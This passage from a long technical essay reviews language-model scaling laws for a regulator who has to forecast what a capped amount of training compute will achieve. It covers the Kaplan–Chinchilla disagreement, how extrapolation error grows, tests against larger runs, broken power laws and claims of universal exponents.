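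The sequence also explains Kaplan's two allocation exponents. When Porian and colleagues kept the tuned settings but restored the long warm-up and the old way of counting compute, which left out the last layer, they got 0.717, close to Kaplan's adjusted 0.73. Kaplan's team had noticed the batch-size problem and largely corrected for it in the adjusted exponent. The last layer and the warm-up account for most of the remaining gap with Chinchilla.

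Porian and colleagues knew which result they were looking for, and they tuned their hyperparameters on models trained with 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Chinchilla made standard. This could have biased their results toward that ratio. They think the effect is probably small, because at small model sizes the original hyperparameters already favoured longer training, so tuning for other ratios should gain little. The new hyperparameters were tuned only on RefinedWeb, but they gave nearly the same exponent on OpenWebText2.

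### Agreement on counting, less on training settings

Both papers find that parameter counting is the largest single cause, but they disagree on its size. It shifts the exponent by 0.25 in Pearce and Song's trained models and by 0.13 to 0.17 in Porian and colleagues' runs. This is probably partly because Pearce and Song used smaller models, in which embeddings make up more of the parameter count. Pearce and Song also explain a smaller gap, because they start from Kaplan's adjusted exponent of 0.73, while Porian and colleagues start from the raw 0.88. Porian and colleagues point out that Pearce and Song did not identify the warm-up problem.

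The papers differ more in emphasis than in results on optimiser settings. Pearce and Song conclude that the training scheme matters much less than how parameters are counted. But in their experiment, choosing the best learning rate for each model, rather than one rate for all, lowered the exponent from 0.58 to 0.49. Porian and colleagues' tuning lowered it from 0.60 to 0.50, and they treat tuning as one of three necessary corrections.

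Neither Pearce and Song nor Porian and colleagues found support for the Chinchilla team's explanation that learning-rate decay caused the gap. Pearce and Song found that moving from Kaplan's decay schedule to Chinchilla's raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Porian and colleagues saw a small change in the predicted direction. Pearce and Song trained only five tiny models, so the disagreement over direction may mean little.

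Learning-rate decay still matters for forecasting loss. Porian and colleagues found that it lowers the loss substantially and the benefit persists as compute grows. Warm-up and tuning, by contrast, mostly help small models. A scaling law fitted to runs with a constant learning rate can therefore give the right model size and still predict too high a loss for a developer who uses decay.

The loss exponents remain further apart than the allocation exponents. With tuned settings and a formula that includes a floor, Porian and colleagues got a loss exponent of about 0.1, which is twice Kaplan's adjusted figure but well below Chinchilla's 0.155 to 0.178. Their curve correctly predicted the loss of one larger model, with 901 million parameters and about 8e19 FLOP of training compute, but this is only about three times the compute of the largest runs used in the fit. Porian and colleagues reproduced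 Chinchilla's allocation exponent by correcting Kaplan's experiment, but nobody has reproduced its loss exponent that way.

### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

Later work helps explain why some mistakes in counting parameters distort scaling estimates so much. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* found that the Chinchilla paper is ambiguous about the size of its models. Three interpretations give parameter counts that differ by up to 15.2%, yet all three lead to about 20 tokens per parameter. A roughly proportional error like this mostly changes the constant A rather than the exponents.

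Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters is worse, because it changes a small model by a large percentage and a large model hardly at all. When the same researchers shifted every model's parameter count by a constant of up to about 40 million in either direction, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 and the loss floor from 1.57 to 1.90. The smallest model has 42 million parameters, so the largest shifts are extreme cases, but leaving out embeddings is the same kind of error. Such an error can change the forecast of loss as well as the advice on model size.

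*Skaling* raises a more basic objection. According to its authors, a team at Meta, the earlier reconciliations corrected how researchers fit the law and left Chinchilla's formula intact. Unlike Chinchilla's formula, Kaplan's original one let model size and text interact, and the Meta team restored the interaction with one extra constant, k:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

If k is 1, the new formula is the same as Chinchilla's. On two large sets of runs, the team found k values between 0.31 and 0.45. On the original Chinchilla measurements and a set of models trained on code, k was between 0.77 and 0.90, and the new formula predicted about as well as Chinchilla's.

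The effect on allocation depends on the data. For the Farseer set, the team estimated the best ratio of text to model size from the measured losses, without assuming a formula. The ratio falls with training compute C as C^(−0.14), which corresponds to an allocation exponent of 0.57. Chinchilla's formula, fitted to the same runs, gives 0.49. For the team's own runs, the new formula gives about 0.46. All three exponents are much closer to Chinchilla's 0.50 than to Kaplan's 0.73, but the differences among them suggest that there may be no universal value.

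The new formula also lowers the estimated loss floor. On the Farseer runs, the floor falls from 0.45 to 0.03, and the fitted constants imply that loss falls roughly as C^(−0.072), close to Kaplan's curve, which has no floor. On the team's own runs, the floor falls from 1.75 to 1.14, and the exponent for reducible loss is about 0.10. The team does not conclude that the true floor is near zero. None of its runs is large enough for the loss to level off, so changes in the fitted floor and slope can offset each other, as they did in the Chinchilla fits. This uncertainty is a more serious problem for a regulator than the older dispute about model size.

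Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, speculated that differences in data might also explain part of the gap between Kaplan and Chinchilla. They reported an allocation exponent of 0.578 for OpenWebText2, higher than for their main data set, and attributed the difference to cleaner text. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on OpenWebText2 and suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text, since the data set is small. Even if DeepSeek is right, a change of this size would explain only part of the gap.

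Better text may still change how much compute a given loss requires. *Scaling Laws Revisited* adds a measure of data quality to the scaling law and tests it by corrupting training text with controlled amounts of noise. It reports that cleaner data can substantially reduce the model size needed, and therefore the compute. Because deliberate noise is only a simple stand-in for the flaws in real web text, the more realistic changes studied by Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) are also relevant. For *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, they trained over 2,000 models on 23 data sets that differed in deduplication, filtering or rewriting by a language model. A regulator who applies a law fitted on one data set to a developer with better text could underestimate the next model's performance, even if the law fitted the original data perfectly.

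### Why the error bars missed the disagreement

Kaplan's runs fitted his law well, and his team saw no sign of deviation at the upper end of the range. Porian and colleagues' reproduction shows that such a good fit can be misleading. On RefinedWeb, the straight line for Kaplan's method has an R² of 0.999, slightly better than the 0.997 for the fully corrected version. But its 95% interval for the allocation exponent is 0.82 to 0.85, while the corrected interval is 0.49 to 0.50. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the smallest model size implied by the first interval is about 35 times the largest implied by the second.

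The narrow intervals are statistically valid, but they cover only sampling error. They don't cover errors from leaving out a layer or from the warm-up, because every repetition of the experiment would repeat both choices. Even the properly computed interval from the Chinchilla refit is only about 0.05 wide, while Kaplan's exponent is more than 0.2 away.

*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* measured a similar failure by fitting scaling laws to models that all had the same ratio of training tokens to parameters, then predicting the loss of models with other ratios. For both Kaplan's formula and Chinchilla's, the fit implied a typical error of about 0.05. The actual error was 0.37 for Kaplan's and 0.24 for Chinchilla's, between five and eight times as large. The authors attribute the error for Kaplan's formula to bias, some of it from fits in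 which the optimiser left two constants at their starting values.

In Porian and colleagues' reproduction, long warm-ups and large batches made the small models perform worse than they should have, while leaving out the last layer understated their compute. These errors largely cancelled in the curve of loss against compute. The curve for Kaplan's method nearly coincides with the one for the fully corrected method, so checking it alone would not have revealed a problem. Yet the model sizes the two methods recommend at Chinchilla's budget differ by a factor of about 40.

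Epoch AI refitted Chinchilla's runs, but outsiders cannot do the same with Kaplan's because the raw data from 2020 is not public, as *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes. That paper uses 238 of Porian and colleagues' runs instead. The best evidence about what went wrong therefore comes from other teams, who trained their own models and made different choices. For a forecaster, the spread between these teams' estimates is a better guide to the real uncertainty than the interval any one team reports.

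The three problems that Porian and colleagues found are all worst in small models and fade with scale, so the smallest runs skew the slope of the whole fitted line. In Pearce and Song's formula, the local allocation exponent is 0.61 at 100 million counted parameters and 0.54 at 1 billion, against 0.78 for a line through Kaplan's full range. Kaplan's team could have tested for this with little extra work by refitting their law without the smallest models, then without the next smallest. A regulator can ask a developer to do the same and report how the exponents and the predicted loss change. If they keep moving in one direction, the true relationship is probably curved, and the forecast should not rely on the line's average slope.

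## How error grows with each factor of ten in compute

A scaling law is most reliable near the runs used to fit it, and its errors compound with every factor of ten in compute beyond them. Compute grows tenfold in five years under Nardo's limit of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, and in about 17 months at the current pace of 5x a year. A law that forecasts next year's ceiling well can therefore be a poor guide to the ceiling in 2040.

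### An error in the exponent

Take two power laws that agree at some amount of compute C0 but have exponents that differ by d. At C = 10^k·C0, which is k orders of magnitude further on, the ratio between their predictions is

(C/C0)^d = 10^(k·d)

An error of 0.01 in an exponent changes the prediction by 2.3% after one order of magnitude and by 9.6% after four.

The allocation exponents in the previous section, 0.73 for Kaplan and 0.50 for Chinchilla, differ by 0.23. However far apart the two recommended model sizes are to begin with, they move apart by a further factor of

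- 1.7 after one order of magnitude
- 4.9 after three
- 14 after five

The difference of 0.23 between the two laws' exponents is enough to explain their roughly twelvefold disagreement over the best model size for Chinchilla's compute budget. The laws agree at about 1.4e19 FLOP, where both recommend roughly 340 million parameters, ignoring the difference in how the teams counted them. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with 4.64 orders of magnitude more compute, so the recommendations at that budget differ by a factor of 10^(4.64 × 0.23), or about 12.

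### Why the error band widens

Forecasters don't know the true exponent, so they have to estimate its error from the scatter of their runs. The calculation is simplest for someone who already knows the loss floor. The logarithm of reducible loss (y) then forms a straight line against the logarithm of compute (u), and ordinary least squares gives the best line through K runs. The forecast at a new point u* is a weighted sum of the measured values. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the weight of run j as

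h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū)/S

where ū is the average of the u values and S is the sum of their squared distances from it. If the runs have independent errors with standard deviation σ, the variance of the forecast is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. The cross terms cancel, which leaves the standard formula

Var = σ²·[1/K + (u* − ū)²/S]

The term 1/K reflects uncertainty in the height of the line and is the same at every level of compute. The other term reflects uncertainty in the slope. A least-squares line always passes through the average point of the data, so an error in the slope tilts the line around that point, and the resulting prediction error grows with distance from it. Far from the data, the standard error grows almost in proportion to that distance, measured in orders of magnitude. To include the scatter of the new run, a forecaster adds another σ² to the variance.

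Suppose a laboratory trains five models, one at each power of ten from 1e18 to 1e22 FLOP, and each measurement of reducible loss has an error of about 1%. The fitted line's standard error is 0.4% at 1e20, the centre of the data, 0.8% at 1e22, 1.9% at 1e26 and 2.6% at 1e28. If the laboratory instead trained all five models between 1e20 and 1e22, the narrower range would raise the error at 1e26 to 3.2%, even though the runs would be closer to 1e26 on average.

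The weights also show how much an error in each run changes the forecast. In this example, a 1% error in the largest run moves the forecast at 1e26 by 1.4%. The same error in the smallest run moves it by 1.0% in the opposite direction, and an equal error in the middle run moves it by only 0.2%. Tuning errors bias the forecast because poor tuning can only raise the measured loss. If a laboratory tunes its smallest models badly, the fitted line is too steep and the forecast loss is too low, so a regulator would expect too much of the next model. If it tunes its largest models less thoroughly because they cost the most, the forecast loss is too high, and the next model could be better than the regulator expected.

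The formula gives an error of 2.6% at 1e28 FLOP, which would be excellent for a run a million times larger than any in the fit, but it assumes a straight line and a known floor. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) draws a similar widening band around a set of synthetic runs and states the same two conditions. It also notes that estimating the floor adds further uncertainty.

### Three curves from 1e24 to 1e28 FLOP

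The table below extends three laws from 1e24 FLOP, the starting point of Nardo's limit, to 1e28. Nardo's formula would first permit a run of 1e28 FLOP in 2042. The Chinchilla columns assume the best model size at each level of compute. The last column uses a law with no loss floor and Kaplan's exponent for total loss, 0.057.

| Compute (FLOP) | Refitted Chinchilla law | Original Chinchilla constants | No floor, exponent 0.057 |
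|---|---|---|---|
| 1e24 | 1.96 | 1.90 | 1.96 |
| 1e25 | 1.91 | 1.84 | 1.72 |
| 1e26 | 1.88 | 1.79 | 1.51 |
| 1e27 | 1.86 | 1.76 | 1.32 |
| 1e28 | 1.84 | 1.74 | 1.16 |

The starting value of 1.96 in the last column is only illustrative. It comes from the refitted Chinchilla law because the height of Kaplan's curve is not comparable. Pearce and Song note that the two teams used different data and different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. Losses per token can't be compared across tokenisers, and Kaplan and colleagues say that the constants setting the height of their curves have no fundamental meaning.

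Even so, the floorless curve soon conflicts with both Chinchilla fits, which each have a floor that loss cannot go below at any amount of compute. The curve falls below the refit's floor of 1.82 at about 4e24 FLOP and below the original floor of 1.69 at about 1.3e25. At 1e28, it is far below both floors even with Kaplan's adjusted exponent of 0.050, which gives a loss of 1.24.

The loss predictions of the two Chinchilla fits differ by 0.06 at 1e24 and 0.10 at 1e28, and the gap eventually levels off at 0.12, the difference between their floors. The gap at 1e28 is small compared with the fits' distance from the floorless curve, but it is nearly as large as the total improvement of 0.11 that the refit predicts from 10,000 times the compute. The refit is also uncertain on its own. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of its floor at 0.03, about the same as the 0.028 of reducible loss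 it predicts at 1e28.

Vance pointed out the difference in long-run behaviour in *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, a forum post written two months after the Chinchilla paper. Vance rearranged the two laws to fit on one plot, using 0.05 as Kaplan's exponent. From 1e20 to 1e22 FLOP, the formulas give losses within 0.05 of each other. At 1e28 FLOP, they give 1.05 and 1.74.

Kaplan's team had already warned that its law could not hold forever, because natural language is not fully predictable and loss must level off above zero. The team also found that two of its own fits contradicted each other at large scale. In its most efficient training runs, the amount of text (D) grows only as about C^0.26, where C is compute. Its law for models with limited text has loss falling as D^(−0.095), so loss can fall no faster than about C^(−0.03). But its compute law has loss falling as C^(−0.050), so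 the compute law must eventually predict a lower loss than the limited-text law allows.

The two lines cross at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, or 8.6e23 FLOP, and a loss of about 1.7. Kaplan's team concluded that the scaling laws must break down at or before this point, and conjectured that 1.7 might be close to the true unpredictability of text. They described the location as uncertain by an order of magnitude in either direction. It is this uncertain because the slopes differ by only about 0.02, so a 5% error in the height of either line moves the crossing by about a factor of ten. On the central estimate, even the first row of the table's floorless column is past the point where the law breaks down. Anyone who used the 2020 law to forecast a run of 1e28 FLOP would have ignored a limit that Kaplan's team published with it.

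### Converting a loss error into compute

A regulator who permits compute needs to know how much extra compute an error in loss is worth. As Zhao and Ren show, one can turn the fitted law around to get the compute needed for a given reducible loss:

C = (k/(L − E))^(1/γ)

If the forecast of reducible loss is r times the true value, the new model is as good as the forecaster would have expected from r^(1/γ) times the compute, where γ is the loss exponent. With the refitted exponent of 0.178, a forecast that is 10% too high is equivalent to 1.1^(1/0.178), or about 1.7, times the compute. This is 0.23 OOM, which is 1.2 years of growth under Nardo's limit and about four months at the current pace. By the same formula, halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute, so progress from compute alone is slow at this exponent.

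Most papers report errors as a percentage of total loss or as a plain difference, which are harder to interpret. Suppose a model's total loss is 1% lower than the refitted Chinchilla law predicts. At 1e21 FLOP, that improvement is equivalent to using 1.3 times the compute. At 1e26 FLOP, it is equivalent to using 7.4 times the compute, or more than four years of growth under Nardo's limit, because reducible loss has shrunk from 21% of the total to about 3%. So if a forecasting method's percentage error stays the same at every scale, its error measured in compute grows.

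The size of the sampling error in γ follows from the errors in the two exponents that determine it, α for model size and β for text. Since γ = αβ/(α+β), a small change in α changes γ by a² times as much, where a is the allocation exponent, and a small change in β changes it by (1−a)² times as much. Besiroglu and colleagues report standard errors of 0.02 for both α and β. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of γ is

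0.02·√(0.51⁴ + 0.49⁴) ≈ 0.007

They may well not be independent, but 0.007 is a reasonable guide to the size.

The two Chinchilla fits differ in γ by 0.178 − 0.155 = 0.023, more than three times the 0.007 error. Over four orders of magnitude in compute, an error of 0.007 changes reducible loss by 7%, equivalent to a 1.4-fold change in compute. An error of 0.023 changes it by 24%, equivalent to a 3.3-fold change. Most of the gap between the fits came from the optimiser stopping early, not from sampling. These figures assume that the forecaster has the right loss floor.

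### Tests against larger runs

Several teams have tested their forecasts on runs with more compute than any they had used for the fit. The best-known test is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss, described in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using any partial results, and measured loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data.

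OpenAI says the forecast was highly accurate and plots the result, but gives no error figure, so outsiders cannot convert the error into compute. It is also a single success that the developer chose to publish. Still, four orders of magnitude is a large extrapolation, and a forecast made without partial results is a stronger test than a curve fitted afterwards. OpenAI trained the small models with the same methodology as GPT-4, and had designed its training methods to behave predictably at different scales. The result is little evidence about how well forecasts work for a developer who changes its methods between the small runs and the large one.

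A forecast may have to extrapolate much further than one year's growth in compute. Nardo's limit would let the largest run grow by only 0.2 orders of magnitude in a year, but a forecaster who fits only runs with little compute, as OpenAI did, has to extrapolate across four orders of magnitude to reach the frontier.

Public suites of training runs allow more exact tests. The Marin project, an open research community, released one called Delphi in 2026. It has 81 runs between 3e18 and 3e20 FLOP and seven larger ones (three at 1e21, three at 1e22 and one at 1e23). All 88 follow the same training recipe. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasts of the seven larger runs, including an earlier one by the Delphi team and one from the Chinchilla formula fitted to the smaller runs. The paper's own method starts from that Chinchilla fit and uses a machine-learning model to predict how far each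 run will depart from it, given the run's settings.

*Predict before you train* (2026) tested extrapolation outside language. It fitted a scaling law to models of particle collisions, using only runs below 1e19 FLOP, and then predicted five larger runs. The table compares the results with those for Delphi. A nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms, as in the figures above.

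| Forecast | Distance beyond the largest fitted run | Error in loss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 4 OOM | Not published |
| Delphi team, seven runs | 0.5 to 2.5 OOM | 0.018 nats on average |
| Chinchilla formula, same seven runs | 0.5 to 2.5 OOM | 0.149 nats on average |
| *Meta Models*, runs at 1e21 FLOP | 0.5 OOM | 0.005 nats |
| *Meta Models*, runs at 1e22 FLOP | 1.5 OOM | 0.006 nats |
| *Meta Models*, run at 1e23 FLOP | 2.5 OOM | 0.032 nats |
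| *Predict before you train*, five runs | Up to 2.1 OOM | 0.26% on average, 0.66% at most |

The refitted Chinchilla law predicts that loss falls by about 0.11 nats between 1e22 and 1e23 FLOP. The Chinchilla formula's average error on the large runs is bigger than this drop, while the Delphi team's forecast missed by about a sixth of it. These comparisons are rough because Delphi's test text is different. Both forecasts used the same 81 small runs, so the eightfold difference in error came from the choice of method.

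Error grows with distance even for the most accurate method. *Meta Models* reports an average error of 0.0044 nats when its method predicts one of the seven smaller compute budgets from the other six. This common check of a fit gives a good idea of the error at 1e21 and 1e22, but the error at 1e23 is seven times as large. Some of the jump may be chance, since only one run reached that scale. *Meta Models* also made its predictions after the results were public.

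The choice of formula matters in other suites too. *Skaling* held out 112 of the Farseer runs that used the most compute and fitted several laws to runs that used less. Its own formula, which lets the effects of model size and amount of training text interact, had an average error of 0.60%. The Chinchilla formula's error was 3.9 times as large overall, and 3.47% for runs near the best ratio of text to model size. Errors near that ratio matter most to a regulator, because a developer at the compute ceiling has a strong incentive to train there.

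For those near-optimal runs, the simplest law in the comparison was also the most accurate. An ordinary power law fitted only to runs with one fixed ratio of text to model size had an error of 0.77%, against 0.88% for the *Skaling* formula. OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast also used a simple curve based on compute alone. A developer can't use such a curve to decide how to divide compute between model size and text, but a regulator who only wants to know the loss may not need to.

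*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), from a European project to build open language models, also found that a law that simply adds a model-size term and a data term left a pattern in the errors. Extra text helped large models more than small ones. A revised law was substantially more accurate, predicting the losses of held-out 1.7-billion-parameter models to within about 0.006.

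How accurate a forecast needs to be depends on its purpose. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a law to models with 14 million and 30 million parameters and tested it on models two to twenty times the size of the larger one. The typical error in the logarithm of loss was 0.079, or about 8% of the loss, compared with 0.048 on the runs used for the fit. The paper calls this a clean transfer, and it may be accurate enough for the paper's question, which is how much a model gains from repeated text. But the refitted Chinchilla law predicts that total loss will fall by only 6% from 1e24 to 1e28 FLOP, so an 8% error would be larger than the entire change a regulator wanted to forecast.

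### Good fits near the data, wide disagreement beyond it

Lourie and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, tested how much one can learn from very small models by fitting scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and checking the forecasts on models with up to 268 million. The forecasts were good over that range. With thorough tuning, the typical error at 268 million parameters was about 0.004 bits per character, no larger than at 134 million.

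That accuracy took far more tuning than most studies do. When Lourie and colleagues tried only four combinations of settings at each model size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and it became accurate only at 256. Small models are harder to tune because good settings are rarer. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training also cut the squared error on the largest models by 98%.

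Lourie and colleagues drew several independent samples of 128 runs at each of four model sizes and fitted a scaling law to each sample. The data, models and formula were the same for every sample, so the fitted curves could differ only through sampling error. The curves agreed closely near the measured scales and spread apart at larger ones. Far beyond the measured scales, the forecast is little more than an estimate of the loss floor, and that estimate varied widely between samples. They conclude that estimates of the floor are unreliable until the measured losses begin to level off, which the losses of small models are nowhere near doing.

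In one experiment by Lourie and colleagues, an assumption about the loss floor changed which of two language model designs was predicted to do better at larger sizes. The designs differed in where they put the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the model at a manageable size. Pre-norm puts them before each main block of the model, and post-norm puts them after. Pre-norm did better at every size tested. When the researchers fitted a separate loss floor for each design, the curves crossed beyond the tested range, and post-norm was predicted to do better from there on. When they fitted one shared floor, pre-norm was predicted to stay ahead. Both fits were about equally accurate on the held-out models, so the data could not show which forecast was right. The researchers chose pre-norm, partly because it was easier to tune and partly because they trusted the comparison most within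 the range they had measured.

A developer can correct that choice later if it turns out badly, but a regulator who has to predict what a run of 1e27 FLOP will achieve cannot rely only on the region near small runs. Narrowing the range of plausible floors takes larger runs.

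## When the fitted curve stops describing larger models

The error bands in the previous section are valid only if the fitted formula stays correct beyond the data. If the true curve bends away from the formula, the forecast can miss by far more than the bands allow. A bootstrap cannot detect this kind of error, called form error.

The laboratory with five models between 1e18 and 1e22 FLOP forecast reducible loss at 1e26 FLOP with a standard error of 1.9%. Its five models would give the same results whether or not the exponent of reducible loss changed above 1e23 FLOP. If the exponent is 0.05 up to that point and 0.03 after it, reducible loss at 1e26 FLOP is 15% above the forecast, almost eight standard errors, and the developer would need 100 times more compute to reach the forecast value. If the exponent instead rises to 0.07, a run of 1.4e25 FLOP already reaches the loss forecast for 1e26.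 Under Nardo's limit, the developer would then reach that loss more than four years earlier than forecast.

### One exponent or two

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a single exponent may not be enough. The paper is about optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training, and reports results for models with 46 million to 2.6 billion parameters, trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. For AdamW, the standard optimiser, a law without a floor gave an exponent of 0.044 for total loss. A law with a floor of about 0.99, fitted to the same runs, gave an exponent of 0.065 for reducible loss.

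They also collected exponents from earlier work, reading some of them off published figures:

| Runs | Exponent without a floor (total loss) | Exponent with a floor (reducible loss) |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, 2020 | 0.050 | – |
| GPT-3 | 0.048 | – |
| DeepSeek, 2024 | 0.048 | – |
| Chinchilla | 0.05 | 0.154 |
| GPT-4 | 0.067 | 0.120 |

Four other studies that left out the floor got 0.048 to 0.056. Much of the apparent disagreement between published exponents therefore comes from the choice of formula. Ferbach and colleagues suggest that the common value near 0.05 may be an average over two phases, and they fitted a law with an exponent for each:

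L(C) = E + k₁·C^(−γ₁) + k₂·C^(−γ₂)

Their summary gives exponents of 0.115 for the steep term and 0.032 for the gentle one, while their tables give 0.125 and 0.034 for AdamW. The steep term makes up only 18% of the loss in the smallest run and 8% in the largest, so its exponent is easy to misread. With the constants in the tables, the slope of total loss changes only from 0.050 to 0.040 over the range of the data. The law with one exponent and a floor gives almost the same slopes, 0.048 and 0.039, and its R² is just as high.

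All these figures exclude embeddings from the compute total. When Ferbach and colleagues included them, the two-exponent law did fit better, with an R² of 0.99996 against 0.9971, and the steep exponent rose to 0.211. As with Kaplan's law, some of the bend may come from how compute is counted.

At 1e26 FLOP, embeddings are a negligible share of compute, so the two conventions should give the same predictions. The table extends the fitted AdamW laws to that point, which is about five orders of magnitude more compute than the largest run. The published constants are rounded, so the second decimal is approximate.

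| Formula | Loss at 1e26 FLOP, embeddings left out | Loss at 1e26 FLOP, embeddings included |
|---|---|---|
| One exponent, no floor | 1.51 | 1.41 |
| One exponent and a floor | 1.69 | 1.65 |
| Two exponents and a floor | 1.62 | 1.72 |

Adding a second exponent lowers the forecast under one convention and raises it under the other. A regulator could not even tell from these runs whether the simpler law's forecast is too high or too low.

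The GPT-4 figures are the best evidence that a fitted curve can keep describing larger models. OpenAI's published plot covers about ten orders of magnitude in compute. Ferbach and colleagues extracted its points, and a law with one exponent and a floor fits them with an R² of 0.9999, compared with 0.96 without the floor. One exponent can evidently hold over a very long range when a developer keeps its methods consistent, as OpenAI did for those runs.

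### Broken power laws

The general form for a curve that bends is older. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a smoothly broken power law:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ [1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ)]^(−cᵢ·fᵢ)

Here y is the measure of performance, x is compute or another measure of scale, and a is the limiting value. The product has one factor for each break. Well below the break at dᵢ, the factor is close to 1 and has little effect. Well above the break, it is roughly proportional to x^(−cᵢ), so the exponent has changed by cᵢ. The constant fᵢ sets how gradual the change is. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) describes a curve with n breaks as n + 1 power laws joined together.

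A break can make the curve steeper or shallower, or even reverse its direction. The two-exponent law above, by contrast, can represent progress that slows down but not progress that speeds up, because its gentler term always dominates eventually. Caballero and colleagues report that their form extrapolates considerably more accurately than others on a large set of tasks. It can also fit double descent, where error falls, rises and falls again, and the sudden improvements seen on some tasks.

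The extra flexibility helps only if the data already show some sign of the break. Suppose the exponent will fall by 0.02 one order of magnitude beyond the largest run. If the break is gradual (f = 1), it raises the reducible loss of that run by about 0.2%, well below the 1% measurement error in the earlier example. If the break is sharp, the effect is far smaller. Each break also adds three constants to estimate, so a forecaster who allows for a break that the data do not show will get a very wide range. That range may still represent the uncertainty better than a narrow one from a formula that allows no break.

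### Which runs go into the fit

If the true curve bends even slightly, the fitted constants depend on which part of it the runs cover. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found this sensitivity in the reconstructed Chinchilla data and in nearly all their own experiments, and report that their bootstrap intervals do not account for it. In almost every case, they also had to exclude the lowest and highest compute values by hand. They do not publish how much the constants change with the range of runs.

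As a rough illustration, a straight line without a floor fitted to the AdamW curve would have a slope of about 0.050 near the smallest runs and 0.040 near the largest. Extending both slopes from the largest run to 1e26 FLOP gives losses about 12% apart. This gap is several times the change in total loss that the refitted Chinchilla law predicts between 1e24 and 1e26 FLOP.

Barkeshli and colleagues also tested whether Chinchilla's exponent for text is the same for every model size. They fitted a separate curve of loss against text for each size, and the exponent ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, with an average of 0.41. The standard five-constant formula gives 0.37 for every size. The separate curves had about a sixth of the formula's squared error, but they use many more constants. In a fairer test on held-out runs, a small neural network fitted to the losses had nearly half the error of the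 Chinchilla formula. The team used the network only to fill gaps within the measured range, and it gave an exponent of 0.16 for reducible loss there, close to the refit's 0.178. The Chinchilla formula summarizes the average trend fairly well, but it misses structure that could matter beyond the measured range.

### The case for universal exponents

Some researchers think the exponents are much more stable than all this suggests. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, a position paper, argue that current language models share a fixed set of exponents and that only the coefficients vary with data and design. They trace the exponents to three mechanisms:

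- Softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, slows learning once predictions become confident. The loss from limited training then falls as D^(−1/3).
- A model stores more concepts than its width has dimensions, so the concepts interfere with one another. This part of the loss is inversely proportional to width.
- Layers do similar work and average out one another's errors, which makes the last part inversely proportional to depth.

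The number of parameters, N, grows as width squared times depth, so for models with the best shape, the width and depth terms combine into a single term that falls as N^(−1/3). With α = β = 1/3, the formula from the second section gives γ = 1/6, or about 0.167, for reducible loss. This lies between the published and refitted Chinchilla values.

For Chinchilla, Liu and Gore kept 235 of the 245 reconstructed runs, grouped them by compute and estimated the best loss in each of seven groups. A curve with an exponent of 1/6 fits these seven points with an R² of 0.9995. For Farseer, they kept 324 of 404 runs and got an R² of 0.9953 on 18 points. These values are weaker evidence than they seem, because the method for estimating each point already assumed exponents of 1/3 for the size and text terms.

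Their fits with free exponents are a better test. On Chinchilla, the exponents were 0.34 ± 0.01 for text, 0.87 ± 0.06 for width and 0.97 ± 0.20 for depth. On Farseer, they were 0.349 ± 0.009 for text and 0.30 ± 0.01 for model size. The model-size exponent is three standard errors below 1/3, but the two Farseer exponents together imply γ = 0.161, still close to 1/6.

The fit also depends on which runs are included. Liu and Gore dropped the ten Chinchilla runs trained on the least text and the 80 Farseer runs with the highest loss, choosing the cutoffs that gave the smallest standard errors. They excluded these runs because their law is meant only for large, well-trained models. But the *Skaling* formula fitted the Farseer suite with almost no loss floor and an exponent of about 0.072. Both curves fit the measured runs well but imply very different returns to compute.

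Experiments by Barkeshli and colleagues also count against a universal exponent, at least for small models. They trained two-layer models on artificial text in which each token depended only on the one before it. The model-size exponent averaged 0.98, compared with about 0.50 on real text with the same training method. Liu and Gore accept that exponents can depend on the data early in training, before predictions become confident. They also say that nobody knows what determines the boundary between one set of exponents and another, so their theory does not rule out a further bend in the curve.

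If Liu and Gore are right, a regulator's forecast would become narrower, because a year of growth under Nardo's limit would lower reducible loss by 7.4% for every developer that kept its methods unchanged. With the *Skaling* exponent, the figure is 3.3%. Fixing the exponent also removes most of the trade-off between slope and floor. Two versions of Liu and Gore's law, fitted to the same Chinchilla runs, predict losses of 1.84 and 1.86 at 1e26 FLOP, while the original and refitted Chinchilla constants give 1.79 and 1.88.

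The forecast would still depend on the coefficients, which developers are trying to improve. With an exponent of 1/6, lowering the compute coefficient by 10% has the same effect as multiplying compute by 1.9, which is more than the limit allows in a year. The regulator would have to remeasure the coefficients for each new training method.

### Limited text and changing methods

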